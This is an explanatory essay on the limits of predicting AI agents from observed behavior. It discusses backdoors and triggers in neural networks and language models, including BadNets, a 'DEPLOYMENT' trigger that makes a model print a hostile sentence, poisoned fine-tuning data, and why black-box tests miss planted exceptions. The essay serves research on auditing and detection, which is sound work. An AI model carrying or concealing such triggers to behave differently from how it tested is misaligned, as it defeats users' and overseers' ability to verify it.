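# Rare triggers and backdoors: what models fitted to an agent's behavior cannot predict

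## Models fitted to behavior, and inputs that switch behavior

People often predict what an artificial agent, a program that takes in information and chooses actions, will do next from a record of what it has done so far. A *behavior-fitted model* is a description chosen because it matches the agent's recorded inputs and actions, without using any knowledge of the agent's insides. Both "It wants to win" and a neural network with billions of parameters can be such models.

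An agent can have a *trigger*, a feature of the input that switches it to behavior it otherwise does not show. If none of the recorded inputs had that feature, the record is the same as it would be without the trigger, so a model fitted to the record will not predict the switch. People plant some triggers deliberately, and training produces others by accident.

### Fitting a model to behavior

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of work in computer science and game theory, defines a model of an agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action or current goal. The survey's classic example is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player of a game counts how often the opponent has made each move and treats those frequencies as probabilities. A player who has seen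 "left" in 70 of 100 rounds expects "left" next time with probability 0.7.

Real agents respond to circumstances, so a better model keeps separate counts for each situation. But it is hard to know which circumstances matter. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the model omits something the agent's decisions depend on. Including everything leaves little data for each situation, because *n* past observations that can each take *m* values produce up to *m* to the power *n* situations.

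One way around this is to assume the agent has preferences and work out what they are. A *utility function* U assigns a number to every outcome, so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. *Utility Engineering* (2025) explains that this works when the preferences are coherent, meaning free of internal contradiction. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, since any rescaling that keeps the order describes the same preferences.

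In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models by offering each one pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or in another, and recording which it picked. The utilities predicted choices that had been held back from the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, which is very good by the usual standard. The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The outcome ranked high in the model's fitted utilities in half the prompts and low in the other half. Other language models judged the pieces blind and preferred the high-utility version 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred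 the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The utilities that predicted the models' choices therefore did not predict how well they wrote, even though nobody had hidden a trigger in the models.

Some of that gap may come from asking about hypothetical outcomes. Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which show in choices that have consequences for the chooser. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to measure revealed preferences by making 20 language models carry out whichever task they picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like alphabetizing, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. Choices with consequences are better evidence than hypothetical ones, but these results are evidence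 only about the pairs of tasks that the researchers offered.

A modeler can also skip preferences and train a neural network to copy the agent directly. The simplest version is behavioral cloning. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), it treats recorded pairs of situation and action as ordinary training examples and adjusts the network to minimize its average error over them. A situation that appears nowhere in the recordings contributes nothing to that average.

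A network can be trained to copy people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. In all but one experiment, the resulting network, Centaur, predicted the behavior of participants outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did. It also predicted behavior well in some modified experiments, such as one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

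Centaur did worse on a stranger input. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever the surrounding text. A model that followed this order would have stopped resembling the recorded participants, who never received it. Centaur's predictions matched the participants' choices less well than before, but still better than the specialized models' predictions did on all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding attribute this to the network's reliance on statistical regularities in the sequences of responses. The test covered only the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, but it shows that a model can closely fit held-out people and still ignore the instructions.

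### The physical, design and intentional stances

Most models fitted to behavior are informal. Someone watches an agent for a while and concludes that it wants X and believes Y. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without studying mouse brains or maze experiments, just by assuming that it believes the cat is at one hole and the cheese at the other, and that it wants to eat and to stay alive.

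Dennett calls this the *intentional stance* and distinguishes it from two other ways of predicting a system. Someone taking the *physical stance* uses the system's material makeup and the laws of nature. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the parts will do what they are meant to do. Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock in *True Believers*. Almost anyone can say when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if it were filled with liquid helium, only the physical stance would still work. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's standard case is a chess computer. Its program may be too complicated for even its designers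 to follow, but an opponent can often guess its reply by looking for the best move on the board.

An observer taking the intentional stance starts with the beliefs and desires the system *ought* to have. These become a behavior-fitted model when the observer picks or revises them to match a record of behavior, as people constantly do. Dennett notes that when a prediction about someone fails, we first suppose that the person did not hear or did not know, and question their rationality only later. This flexibility makes the intentional stance easy to fit to almost any past behavior. For artificial agents, though, its appeal is in predicting future behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather brings a shortage of food. Someone who describes the bear this way can make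 a reasonable guess about what it will do in a warmer climate, where no one has observed it.

Dennett acknowledged that predictions from the design stance fail when something breaks. Predictions from the intentional stance can fail for that reason too, or because of what he calls "short-circuit falsifications", design flaws that the stance gives no way to foresee. He also mentions systems designed to malfunction after a certain time, for which malfunctioning is part of functioning properly. A planted trigger is similar, and philosophers can disagree about whether it refutes the intentional stance or only shows a limit to where it applies.

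### Triggers, backdoors and random errors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a definition of a triggered language model that works for agents in general. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The agent follows a *conditional policy*:

- if x contains T, the agent draws y from a target distribution pₜ(y | x);
- otherwise, it draws y from a baseline distribution p_b(y | x).

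A distribution here is a list of possible outputs with their probabilities. The definition is meaningful only if the two distributions differ, so that adding T to a request changes what the agent tends to do. In one test model, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the target behavior is to print a fixed hostile sentence whatever else the user has asked. The two-case formula simplifies how real networks behave, since some also switch when they receive only a fragment of the trigger.

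A *backdoor* is a trigger, together with its behavior, that someone put into a system on purpose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the danger for neural networks at a time when many users were paying outside firms to train them. In their scenario, the user tests the finished network on private examples and accepts it if it scores well enough. The attacker therefore needs a network that passes this test but goes wrong on inputs with some secret property. Gu and colleagues built a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was on them. Backdoors of this kind lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, so a good score on the user's test did not show that a network had no backdoor.

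An *unplanned trigger* is one that training creates without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained language models on recipes, most of them harmless. The fish recipes, and only those, contained a poisonous ingredient. When a fifth of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no harmful or malicious answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but it gave such answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It also gave them 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the remark was about a road trip. The researchers deliberately linked fish to poison, so the trigger was only partly unplanned. But the training data contained only recipes, and the training itself spread the harmful behavior to subjects such as money and boredom.

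Commercial models also learn such links unintentionally. Developers assemble the data for the last stages of training from separate batches, each meant to teach some behavior, but the batches also differ in ways nobody chose. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how models learn to associate these differences with the behavior each batch teaches, and reports that the resulting failures are widespread in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1.

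A trigger, whether planted or not, differs from a *random error*. Suppose an agent fails once in a million actions for no reason connected with the input. Its failures can occur on any input, and repeating the input that went wrong will almost certainly give a normal result. A modeler can account for such failures by adding a small error rate to every prediction. Failures from a trigger are concentrated on the inputs that contain it, and they recur when someone repeats those inputs, though not necessarily every time. More than nine in ten answers to the fishing question were normal, but the matching question about a road trip never drew an abnormal answer, and that contrast revealed the trigger.

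### Black-box and white-box access

What an investigator can find out also depends on how much of the system they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines *black-box access* as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyze the outputs. With *white-box access*, the investigator can see everything inside the system. For a neural network, this means they can see the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input), and can train the network further. With *grey-box access*, they can see only some of the internal quantities.

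An investigator who has access to all of a network's weights but judges the network only by its answers still has a model fitted to its behavior.

### The trading agent

A hypothetical software agent makes contracts with other traders. Each order has a six-digit number from 000000 to 999999, so there are 1,000,000 possible numbers. The agent honors every contract unless the order number is one particular value, k, in which case it takes the payment and delivers nothing.

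A cautious trader tests the agent with 10,000 small orders, each with a random number. Each order misses k with probability 999,999/1,000,000, so the chance that all of them miss is that fraction raised to the power 10,000, or about 0.99. The trader will therefore see the agent honor all 10,000 contracts about 99% of the time. The explanation "It wants to keep its agreements" fits this record perfectly, but it also predicts that the agent will honor order k, which the agent never does.

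More elaborate models make the same wrong prediction. A frequency count puts the probability of honoring at 100%. A fitted utility function ranks honoring above breaking, and a network trained on 10,000 examples with the same answer will learn to give that answer. A modeler might guess that order numbers matter and keep a separate count for each one. At least 990,000 of that table's million rows are empty, including row k. The modeler has to fill row k from similar cases, and the agent honors orders k − 1 and k + 1, so the table also predicts that the agent will honor order k.

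Allowing for the limits of the sample doesn't help much either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the probability of a broken contract after 10,000 honored ones at 1 in 10,002, or about 0.01%. That is about a hundred times too high for a randomly numbered order, whose true probability is one in a million, and far too low for order k, whose contract is certain to be broken. The formula gives every order the same probability because nothing in the record distinguishes order k from the others. A person with white-box access who reads the program will find the line that compares the order number with k, and can predict the breach without placing any orders.

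How much harm the mistake does depends on the *input distribution*, the probabilities with which different inputs occur in testing or in use. If order numbers in real trading are random too, the model is right 99.9999% of the time, and someone who trades in small amounts could reasonably accept that. If the numbers count upward, order k comes up at a predictable point, once in every million trades. If an accomplice of the programmer assigns the numbers, the accomplice can give k to the largest contract of the year. The 10,000 test trades look the same in all three cases.

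## Why one record of behavior fits many different agents

The trader who tested the agent with 10,000 small orders can rule out an agent that breaks one contract in ten, because it would almost certainly have broken some contracts in the test. But the record fits an agent that honors every contract just as well as it fits the real one.

### The odds stay where they started

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the agent honors every order, B the hypothesis that it honors every order except k, and E the record of test orders. The *prior* P(H) is the probability of H before the tests, and the *posterior* P(H | E) is its probability after them. The *likelihood* P(E | H) is the probability of getting this record if H is true. Dividing Bayes' rule for H by Bayes' rule for B gives

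P(H | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | B)] × [P(H) / P(B)].

Order k was not among the test orders, so both agents were certain to honor every test order. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, so their ratio is 1 and the tests leave the odds unchanged. A trader who began by thinking H a thousand times as probable as B, or just as probable, should still think so. Repeating the same orders would not change the odds either.

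In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober applies this reasoning to an older puzzle about emeralds and points out that evidence can confirm two rival hypotheses at once. Here the record rules out agents that cheat often, which raises the probabilities of H and B in the same proportion.

In practice the trader doesn't know k and worries that there is an exception somewhere. The record is only slight evidence against that. Ten thousand random orders cover about 9,950 different numbers, so the tests rule out an exception at about 1% of the million possible numbers. If one agent in 1,000 has a single exception at a random number, the tests lower the probability that this agent has one from 0.1% to 0.099%.

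Agents with a single exception are a tiny share of those that fit the record. At least 990,000 numbers remain untested, and an agent could honor or break the contract at each of them, so at least 2^990,000 different agents fit the record perfectly. Some follow no rule and only look up a stored answer for each input, like a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined.

Sober uses an urn to show that a perfect run need not support any prediction about the next case. Suppose someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls, taking each at random from a source that is half red and half green, then draws 250 without putting them back and finds that all are green. The next ball is still as likely to be red as green, because each ball's color is independent of the others. (Sober puts each ball back, which complicates the calculation because the same ball can come up twice.) The trader expects order 10,001 to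 resemble the others because one program handles them all, and programs usually treat similar orders alike. That expectation depends on an assumption about how the agent came to be, which a record of honored contracts cannot replace, however long it is.

### Grue and quus

Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, builds the same kind of exception into the meaning of a word. He supposes that every emerald examined before some time t has been green, and defines "grue" to apply to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald in the record is therefore both green and grue. Continuing the pattern of green emeralds means predicting that the next one, examined after t, will be green, but continuing the pattern of grue emeralds means predicting that it will be blue.

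"All emeralds are grue" therefore describes a rule that switches from green to blue at t. No observation made before t can contain the trigger, however many emeralds people examine.

Goodman argues that "grue" can't be dismissed as an artificial word with a date hidden in it, because "green" would look the same to someone who started with different words. He introduces "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", which mentions the date. The same argument applies to the trading agent. Say that an agent *quonors* an order if it honors the contract and the number is not k, or breaks the contract and the number is k. The agent in the example quonors every order. "It always quonors" is as short and uniform as "it always honors", and the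 10,000 tests fit both descriptions.

Goodman concluded that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He also coined the word "emerose" for emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far have been grue, so the same green emeralds seem to support the prediction that roses examined later will be blue. Goodman argued from examples, and Becker (1977), in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, gave a general proof that any body of data will "confirm" any prediction unless a theory of evidence includes some test of which generalizations can gain support from their instances.

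Saul Kripke raised a related problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of Kripke's invented function, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

In an example from Kripke, a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. In that case, the answer that agrees with past usage is 5. The person can't refute this by pointing to earlier sums, because both rules give the same answers for all of them. As Kripke puts it, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples", and none of this person's examples included the trigger, a number of 57 or more.

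Kripke wanted to know what fact about a person could make it true that they meant plus. One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* discusses, is that the person was always disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who only wants to predict a pocket calculator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the calculator will display something for 68 + 57 whether or not it means anything by the plus sign. But if their record only includes numbers up to 56, they still can't tell from it whether the display will show 125 or 5.

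### Many goals for one agent

An observer who credits an agent with a goal can use it to predict behavior in situations that nobody has observed. But if the observer infers the goal from the record of the agent's behavior, many different goals will fit that record.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that works out goals from behavior. It represents a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. The task is to find the reward function from the policy or samples of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found that the set is large. As The Gradient's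 *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero for everything, so the set always includes that reward function.

For the trading agent, one candidate reward function gives a point for each contract honored. Another gives the same points, except that at order k it gives the point for keeping the payment and delivering nothing. All 10,000 recorded actions are optimal under both, and also under a reward function that is always zero. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it can't separate the other two, because they differ only on order k, which nobody placed.

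Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. Watching the agent in more than one setting can remove some of the rest. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that trade reward against randomness. An observer can recover these agents' reward function up to a constant by watching them act in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. The result depends on knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions.

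If the observer doesn't know that either, the problem gets much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). People don't always act in their own interest. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine. An observer who took every payment as a sign of what people want would conclude that people with higher numbers value wine more. To allow for people's mistakes, they split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) equals the agent's policy π.

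Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. So behavior alone cannot rule out any goal, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

One might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove such silly planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits the agent also generates its policy, since one only has to apply p to R. A pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum, because a few extra instructions are enough to build each of them from the policy:

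- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

A fourth construction takes any sensible pair of goal and planner and reverses both. An agent that wants to honor contracts and plans well acts just like an agent that wants to break them and always pursues the opposite of what it wants. The second description is only a few instructions longer. The two agents will behave alike until someone changes the planner. If a programmer repaired the second agent's planning, it would start breaking contracts.

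Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pairs people would accept as reasonable are a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with informal arguments, such as the number of separate facts that an accurate account of human bias would have to include. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents tend to want and what counts as rational, and that observation cannot supply these. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes such an assumption explicitly. Its behavioral test for an agent's intentions agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and goals, provided that the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it would still choose well if its circumstances changed. Such assumptions can restore some predictions, including bounds on what an agent with a causal model of its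 world will do in new situations.

Even more agents fit the same behavior when their beliefs can vary too. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. It describes a system only by its outward behavior, and a possible state of mind by an imagined environment and a signal for success. An observer may attribute that state of mind to the system if the system's behavior maximizes the chance of at least one success in that environment. The environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

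Every system has at least one such reading, and usually many. If the system is deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same action, at least one reading makes its behavior the only optimal one. We can construct this reading by imagining an environment in which any deviation from the system's actual behavior makes success impossible. The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). An observer can thus describe the trading agent as perfectly rational, believing that success depends on honoring every order except k.

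McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to identify agents by some special feature of their behavior. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible input, so more testing would not help. They grant that their framework cannot rank one reading above another, and they doubt that the made-to-order reading would often be useful. Their doubt seems right, because the observer must already know everything the system will do in order to build that reading, so it predicts nothing new. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is useful for prediction when it is much shorter than a list of the agent's actions, which brings back the question of simplicity.

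### When simplicity is a good guide

Hardly anyone expects the next emerald to be blue. The usual explanation is that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis and simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. This is the main reply to everything above, and it is consistent with Bayes' rule, which doesn't specify the priors.

Simplicity gives the trader a strong reason to doubt an exception at any particular number, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there is one at all. One common way to turn simplicity into a prior is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra *bit*, or binary digit, needed to write it down. Specifying a six-digit number takes about 20 bits. If the instruction to break the contract at that number takes another ten, an agent with an exception at one given number starts out about a billion times less probable than an agent with no exception. But the exception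 could be at any of a million numbers, so all the agents with one exception are together only about a thousand times less probable than the agent with none.

The ten bits are also a guess, and the number depends on the language used for the description. In a language with a basic word for "quonor", the exception adds no length. Switching between two languages changes the length of every description by at most a fixed amount, but as Armstrong and Mindermann note, that amount can be arbitrarily large. Norton argues that green and grue are interchangeable only in highly contrived examples, and that in realistic settings other facts about the world distinguish them. This is a fair point for software, because in ordinary programming languages an exception takes an extra comparison, which a person can find by reading the code but not by seeing only honored contracts.

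Goodman's solution was to favor words that people have often used in past predictions, as they have used "green" and not "grue". Sober finds this mysterious, since a word's history is not evidence about emeralds. He also denies that simplicity is ever a reason in its own right. He suggests that people expect emeralds to match in color because they think emeralds share a physical structure that determines their color. On this view, preferring the simpler hypothesis works when the process that produced the thing rarely produces exceptions. This seems to me the most useful way to approach artificial agents, because people usually know something about how an agent was made.

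If nobody built a network to deceive and it was trained on contracts that contain no exceptions, breaking the contract at order k would not lower its average error on those examples, so the training does not favor breaking it. If the training also favors smooth rules, whose output changes little between similar inputs, the network will treat order k as it treats orders k − 1 and k + 1. The trader's simple prediction is then a good one because of how the network was trained.

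Even without a deceiver, the simple rule can fail on a new kind of input. Chemists had long regarded xenon as inert, but in 1962 Neil Bartlett exposed it to platinum hexafluoride and obtained a compound. Earlier failures to make xenon react were evidence about the substances chemists had tried.

Simplicity is a much worse guide when an adversary chooses the exception. Adding a line of code takes a dishonest programmer almost no effort, so the probability of an exception depends on the programmer's motives and hardly at all on the program's length. Suppose dishonest programmers wrote half the agents on sale and planted an exception in each at a random number. After the trader's agent honors 10,000 test orders, the probability that it has an exception falls from 50% to 49.75%. If the programmers could guess which numbers the trader would test, they would avoid those, and the probability would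 stay at 50%. A dishonest programmer also wants the agent to look simple in testing, so the trader should expect a simple record from honest and dishonest programmers alike.

The preference for simplicity also misleads when the training data contain an exception that the observer's record lacks. Training may well find the simplest rule that fits its examples, but that rule has to cover the exception too. Gu and colleagues planted their road-sign backdoor by adding stop signs with stickers to the training images and labeling them as speed-limit signs. For a buyer whose test images had no stickers, the simplest hypothesis was that the network read signs correctly, but the simplest rule that fit the training images included the sticker.

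## What a rational agent's past choices imply about new situations

An observer can also narrow down the possibilities by assuming that the agent is competent and that its goal is known. Competent here means that the agent always takes the action it expects to work best, and that its expectations are accurate in the environment where people have watched it. Knowing the goal removes the problem of many goals fitting one record. Bellot and colleagues worked out what these assumptions imply about the agent's choices after something in the environment changes. The observer can sometimes prove that the agent will not take a particular action, but can prove almost nothing about what it will do under a condition that was rare in the record.

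### The agent's model of its world

Bellot and colleagues describe the environment with a *structural causal model*, in which a rule sets each variable's value based on other variables and some hidden factors. The hidden factors have fixed probabilities. In a model of a hospital, a rule might determine a patient's recovery based on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure and factors nobody measures.

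An *intervention*, written do(z), replaces the rule for a variable Z with the fixed value z and leaves every other rule unchanged. Setting a variable is different from observing it. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), seeing smoke raises the probability that there is a fire, but turning on a smoke machine does not.

The agent also has a causal model, which may differ from the real one. This model describes how the agent chooses and need not be stored anywhere inside it. The agent takes the decision d with the highest expected *utility* under its model, where utility is written Y and scaled from 0 to 1. The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the correct probability of every outcome there, for every decision it could take. This is a strong assumption, though it may be roughly true of an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The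 observer also knows these outcome probabilities.

Now something in the environment changes, and the agent knows it. The *preference gap* between two decisions, d and d\*, is the utility the agent now expects from d minus the utility it expects from d\*. The observer can't calculate this gap without knowing the agent's model, but can look for the smallest gap among all models that fit the record. If that smallest gap is above zero, the agent will not choose d\*.

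An agent is *weakly predictable* in the new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues use a running example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, d0 and d1. Y is 1 if the patient does well, and Z is 1 if the patient has high blood pressure. Otherwise, each is 0. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is.

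| Type | Blood pressure | Result with d0 | Result with d1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | bad | good |
| 2 | normal | bad | good |
| 3 | normal | good | bad |
| 4 | high | good | good |
| 5 | normal | bad | bad |

The observer sees only the frequencies that this table produces. Treatment d1 works for 60% of patients and d0 for 40%, so an AI that knows nothing about the individual patient chooses d1.

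A hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the high level. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who had high blood pressure anyway. But types 2, 3 and 5 never had it in the record, so there is no evidence about how either treatment would work for them now. Bellot and colleagues give two models that the AI might have, both of which reproduce the table exactly:

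- In the first, once blood pressure is high, d1 works for every type except 2, and d0 works only for type 4. The AI expects success rates of 80% for d1 and 20% for d0, so it chooses d1.
- In the second, d1 works only for types 1 and 4, and d0 works for every type except 1. The AI expects 40% for d1 and 80% for d0, so it chooses d0.

The second model is the worst case for d1 that fits the record. With d1, types 1 and 4 do well, which gives 0.4, and the three unobserved types do badly. With d0, type 4 and all three unobserved types do well, which gives 0.8. The preference gap for d1 over d0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = **−0.4**, the lowest of any model that fits the record.

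In the worst case for d0, only type 4 does well with d0, which gives 0.2, while everyone does well with d1, which gives 1. The gap for d0 over d1 is then −0.8. Both lower bounds are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record is still informative, because without it both bounds would be −1.

Theorem 1 extends this calculation to agents that observe some context c, such as a patient's age, before deciding. For each decision d, write q_d for how often c and z occurred together in the record, u_d for the average utility in those cases, and m_d for how often z was absent. After someone sets Z to z, the lowest utility the agent could expect from d is

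low(d) = (u_d × q_d) / (q_d + m_d),

and the highest it could expect from d\* is

high(d\*) = (u_d\* × q_d\* + m_d\*) / (q_d\* + m_d\*).

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if low(d) is greater than high(d\*) for some pair of decisions. Bellot and colleagues prove the "only if" part by constructing, whenever the inequality fails, two models that both fit the record but disagree about which decision is better. A better analysis of the same record would therefore not help without further assumptions.

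### Conditions that were rare in the record

If the agent observes no context, both denominators equal 1. When utility is either 0 or 1, the smallest possible gap for d1 over d0 becomes

P_d1(z, Y=1) + P_d0(z, Y=0) − 1.

Here P_d1(z, Y=1) is how often z occurred with a good result under d1, and P_d0(z, Y=0) is how often z occurred with a bad result under d0. In the medical example, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8.

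Bellot and colleagues remark loosely that the agent is more likely to be predictable if z was common in the record. Their theorem implies a sharper condition, which they do not state. Let p be the frequency of z, and suppose the decision does not affect it, as when a patient's blood pressure is settled before treatment. The first and second terms count only cases in which z occurred, so each is at most p. The bound is therefore at most 2p − 1, so it can be above zero only if z occurred more than half the time. As p shrinks towards zero, the bound falls to −1, its value with no record at all.

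The record contains direct evidence only about the fraction p of cases in which z occurred without intervention. In the remaining cases, the agent may believe anything about what would happen if someone set Z to z, including that d1 would always fail and d0 would always work. If those cases are the majority, even perfect evidence from the others cannot outweigh them.

Suppose that among patients with z, d1 works for 95% and d0 for only 20%. The bound is then 0.95p + 0.8p − 1:

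| How often z occurred | Smallest possible gap for d1 over d0 | Can the observer rule out d0? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.575 | yes |
| 60% | 0.05 | yes |
| 40% | −0.30 | no |
| 1% | −0.98 | no |
| 1 in a million | −0.999998 | no |

This requirement still holds when the agent can observe a context c. If c and z occurred together in a fraction q of cases, whichever decision the agent took, the same reasoning applied to the full theorem requires p + q to be more than 1. Since q can't be larger than p, the fraction of cases in which z occurred, p must again be more than half.

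The trading agent is an extreme case because order k is so rare that the record barely constrains what a rational agent might expect from breaking that contract. The agent could be right about every order anyone has placed and still expect to profit from cheating on order k. The trader also has much less evidence than the theorem's observer, who knows the results of every decision, including broken contracts, and has enough data to ignore sampling error. The trader has seen 10,000 honored contracts and no broken ones.

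These bounds are worst cases over every set of beliefs that fits the record, and many of those beliefs are bizarre. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of probabilities may be a limitation. A doctor who knows how the medical AI learned could reasonably think it very unlikely that the AI expects d1 to fail for every patient whose blood pressure the second drug has raised. Bellot and colleagues deliberately leave that kind of knowledge out of the theorem to isolate what can be proved from the record alone.

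### Several records, and changes nobody has specified

Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments. In some of them, experimenters have already fixed part of what is about to change. The observer can combine the highest lower limit from one record with the lowest upper limit from another, so the resulting bounds are at least as tight as those from the original environment alone.

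Data from a trial that fixes some of the conditions can help a lot. Suppose the change will set two conditions at once, and each occurred independently in 70% of cases in the original record. Both occurred together in only 49% of cases, and because that is less than half, the observer can't rule out any decision. In a trial where experimenters had fixed the first condition for everyone, the second would still occur in 70% of cases. This raises the ceiling on the bound from −0.02 to 0.4, so a sufficiently one-sided record could rule out a decision. For a trigger, though, someone has to know which conditions to fix, and a trader who thought of placing order k wouldn't need the theorem.

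Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns the rule for some variable has changed but not how, such as a medical AI told only that patients at a new hospital are different. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap between any two decisions could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the record contains. No decision can be ruled out, because the agent might interpret the news in any way.

Some information about the new environment helps, but it may not be enough to predict the AI's choice. Suppose the AI moves to a population of older patients, and both the AI and the observer know that 90% of them have high blood pressure, compared with 40% before. For patients with high blood pressure, Theorem 4 gives lower bounds of about −0.55 for d1 over d0 and −1 for d0 over d1, which are still too low to rule out either treatment. The theorem's bounds are not always the tightest possible, so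 an agent may be predictable even when the theorem does not prove it.

Even in the familiar environment, the record does not determine all of the agent's beliefs. By one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group, such as another gender. By Theorem 5, the range of values that fit the record for the difference the agent believes a change of group would make always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer therefore cannot tell from behavior alone whether the agent believes it is treating someone fairly.

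### Approximate beliefs, bounded rationality and proxy goals

Real agents satisfy the three assumptions only approximately, and Bellot and colleagues relax each of them in turn.

The first relaxation allows the agent's beliefs about the familiar environment to be slightly wrong. If the agent's probability for any event may be off by up to 0.1, the medical bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues estimated these numbers by sampling possible beliefs at random, which can miss the worst case. Moving 0.1 of probability in the least favorable direction for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9.

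An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. Bellot and colleagues model this with a threshold λ, where the agent reliably avoids d\* only if it expects some other decision to be better by more than λ. This makes the agent harder to predict. With λ = 0.2 and no effect of the decision on z, the observer cannot rule anything out unless the condition occurred in more than 60% of cases.

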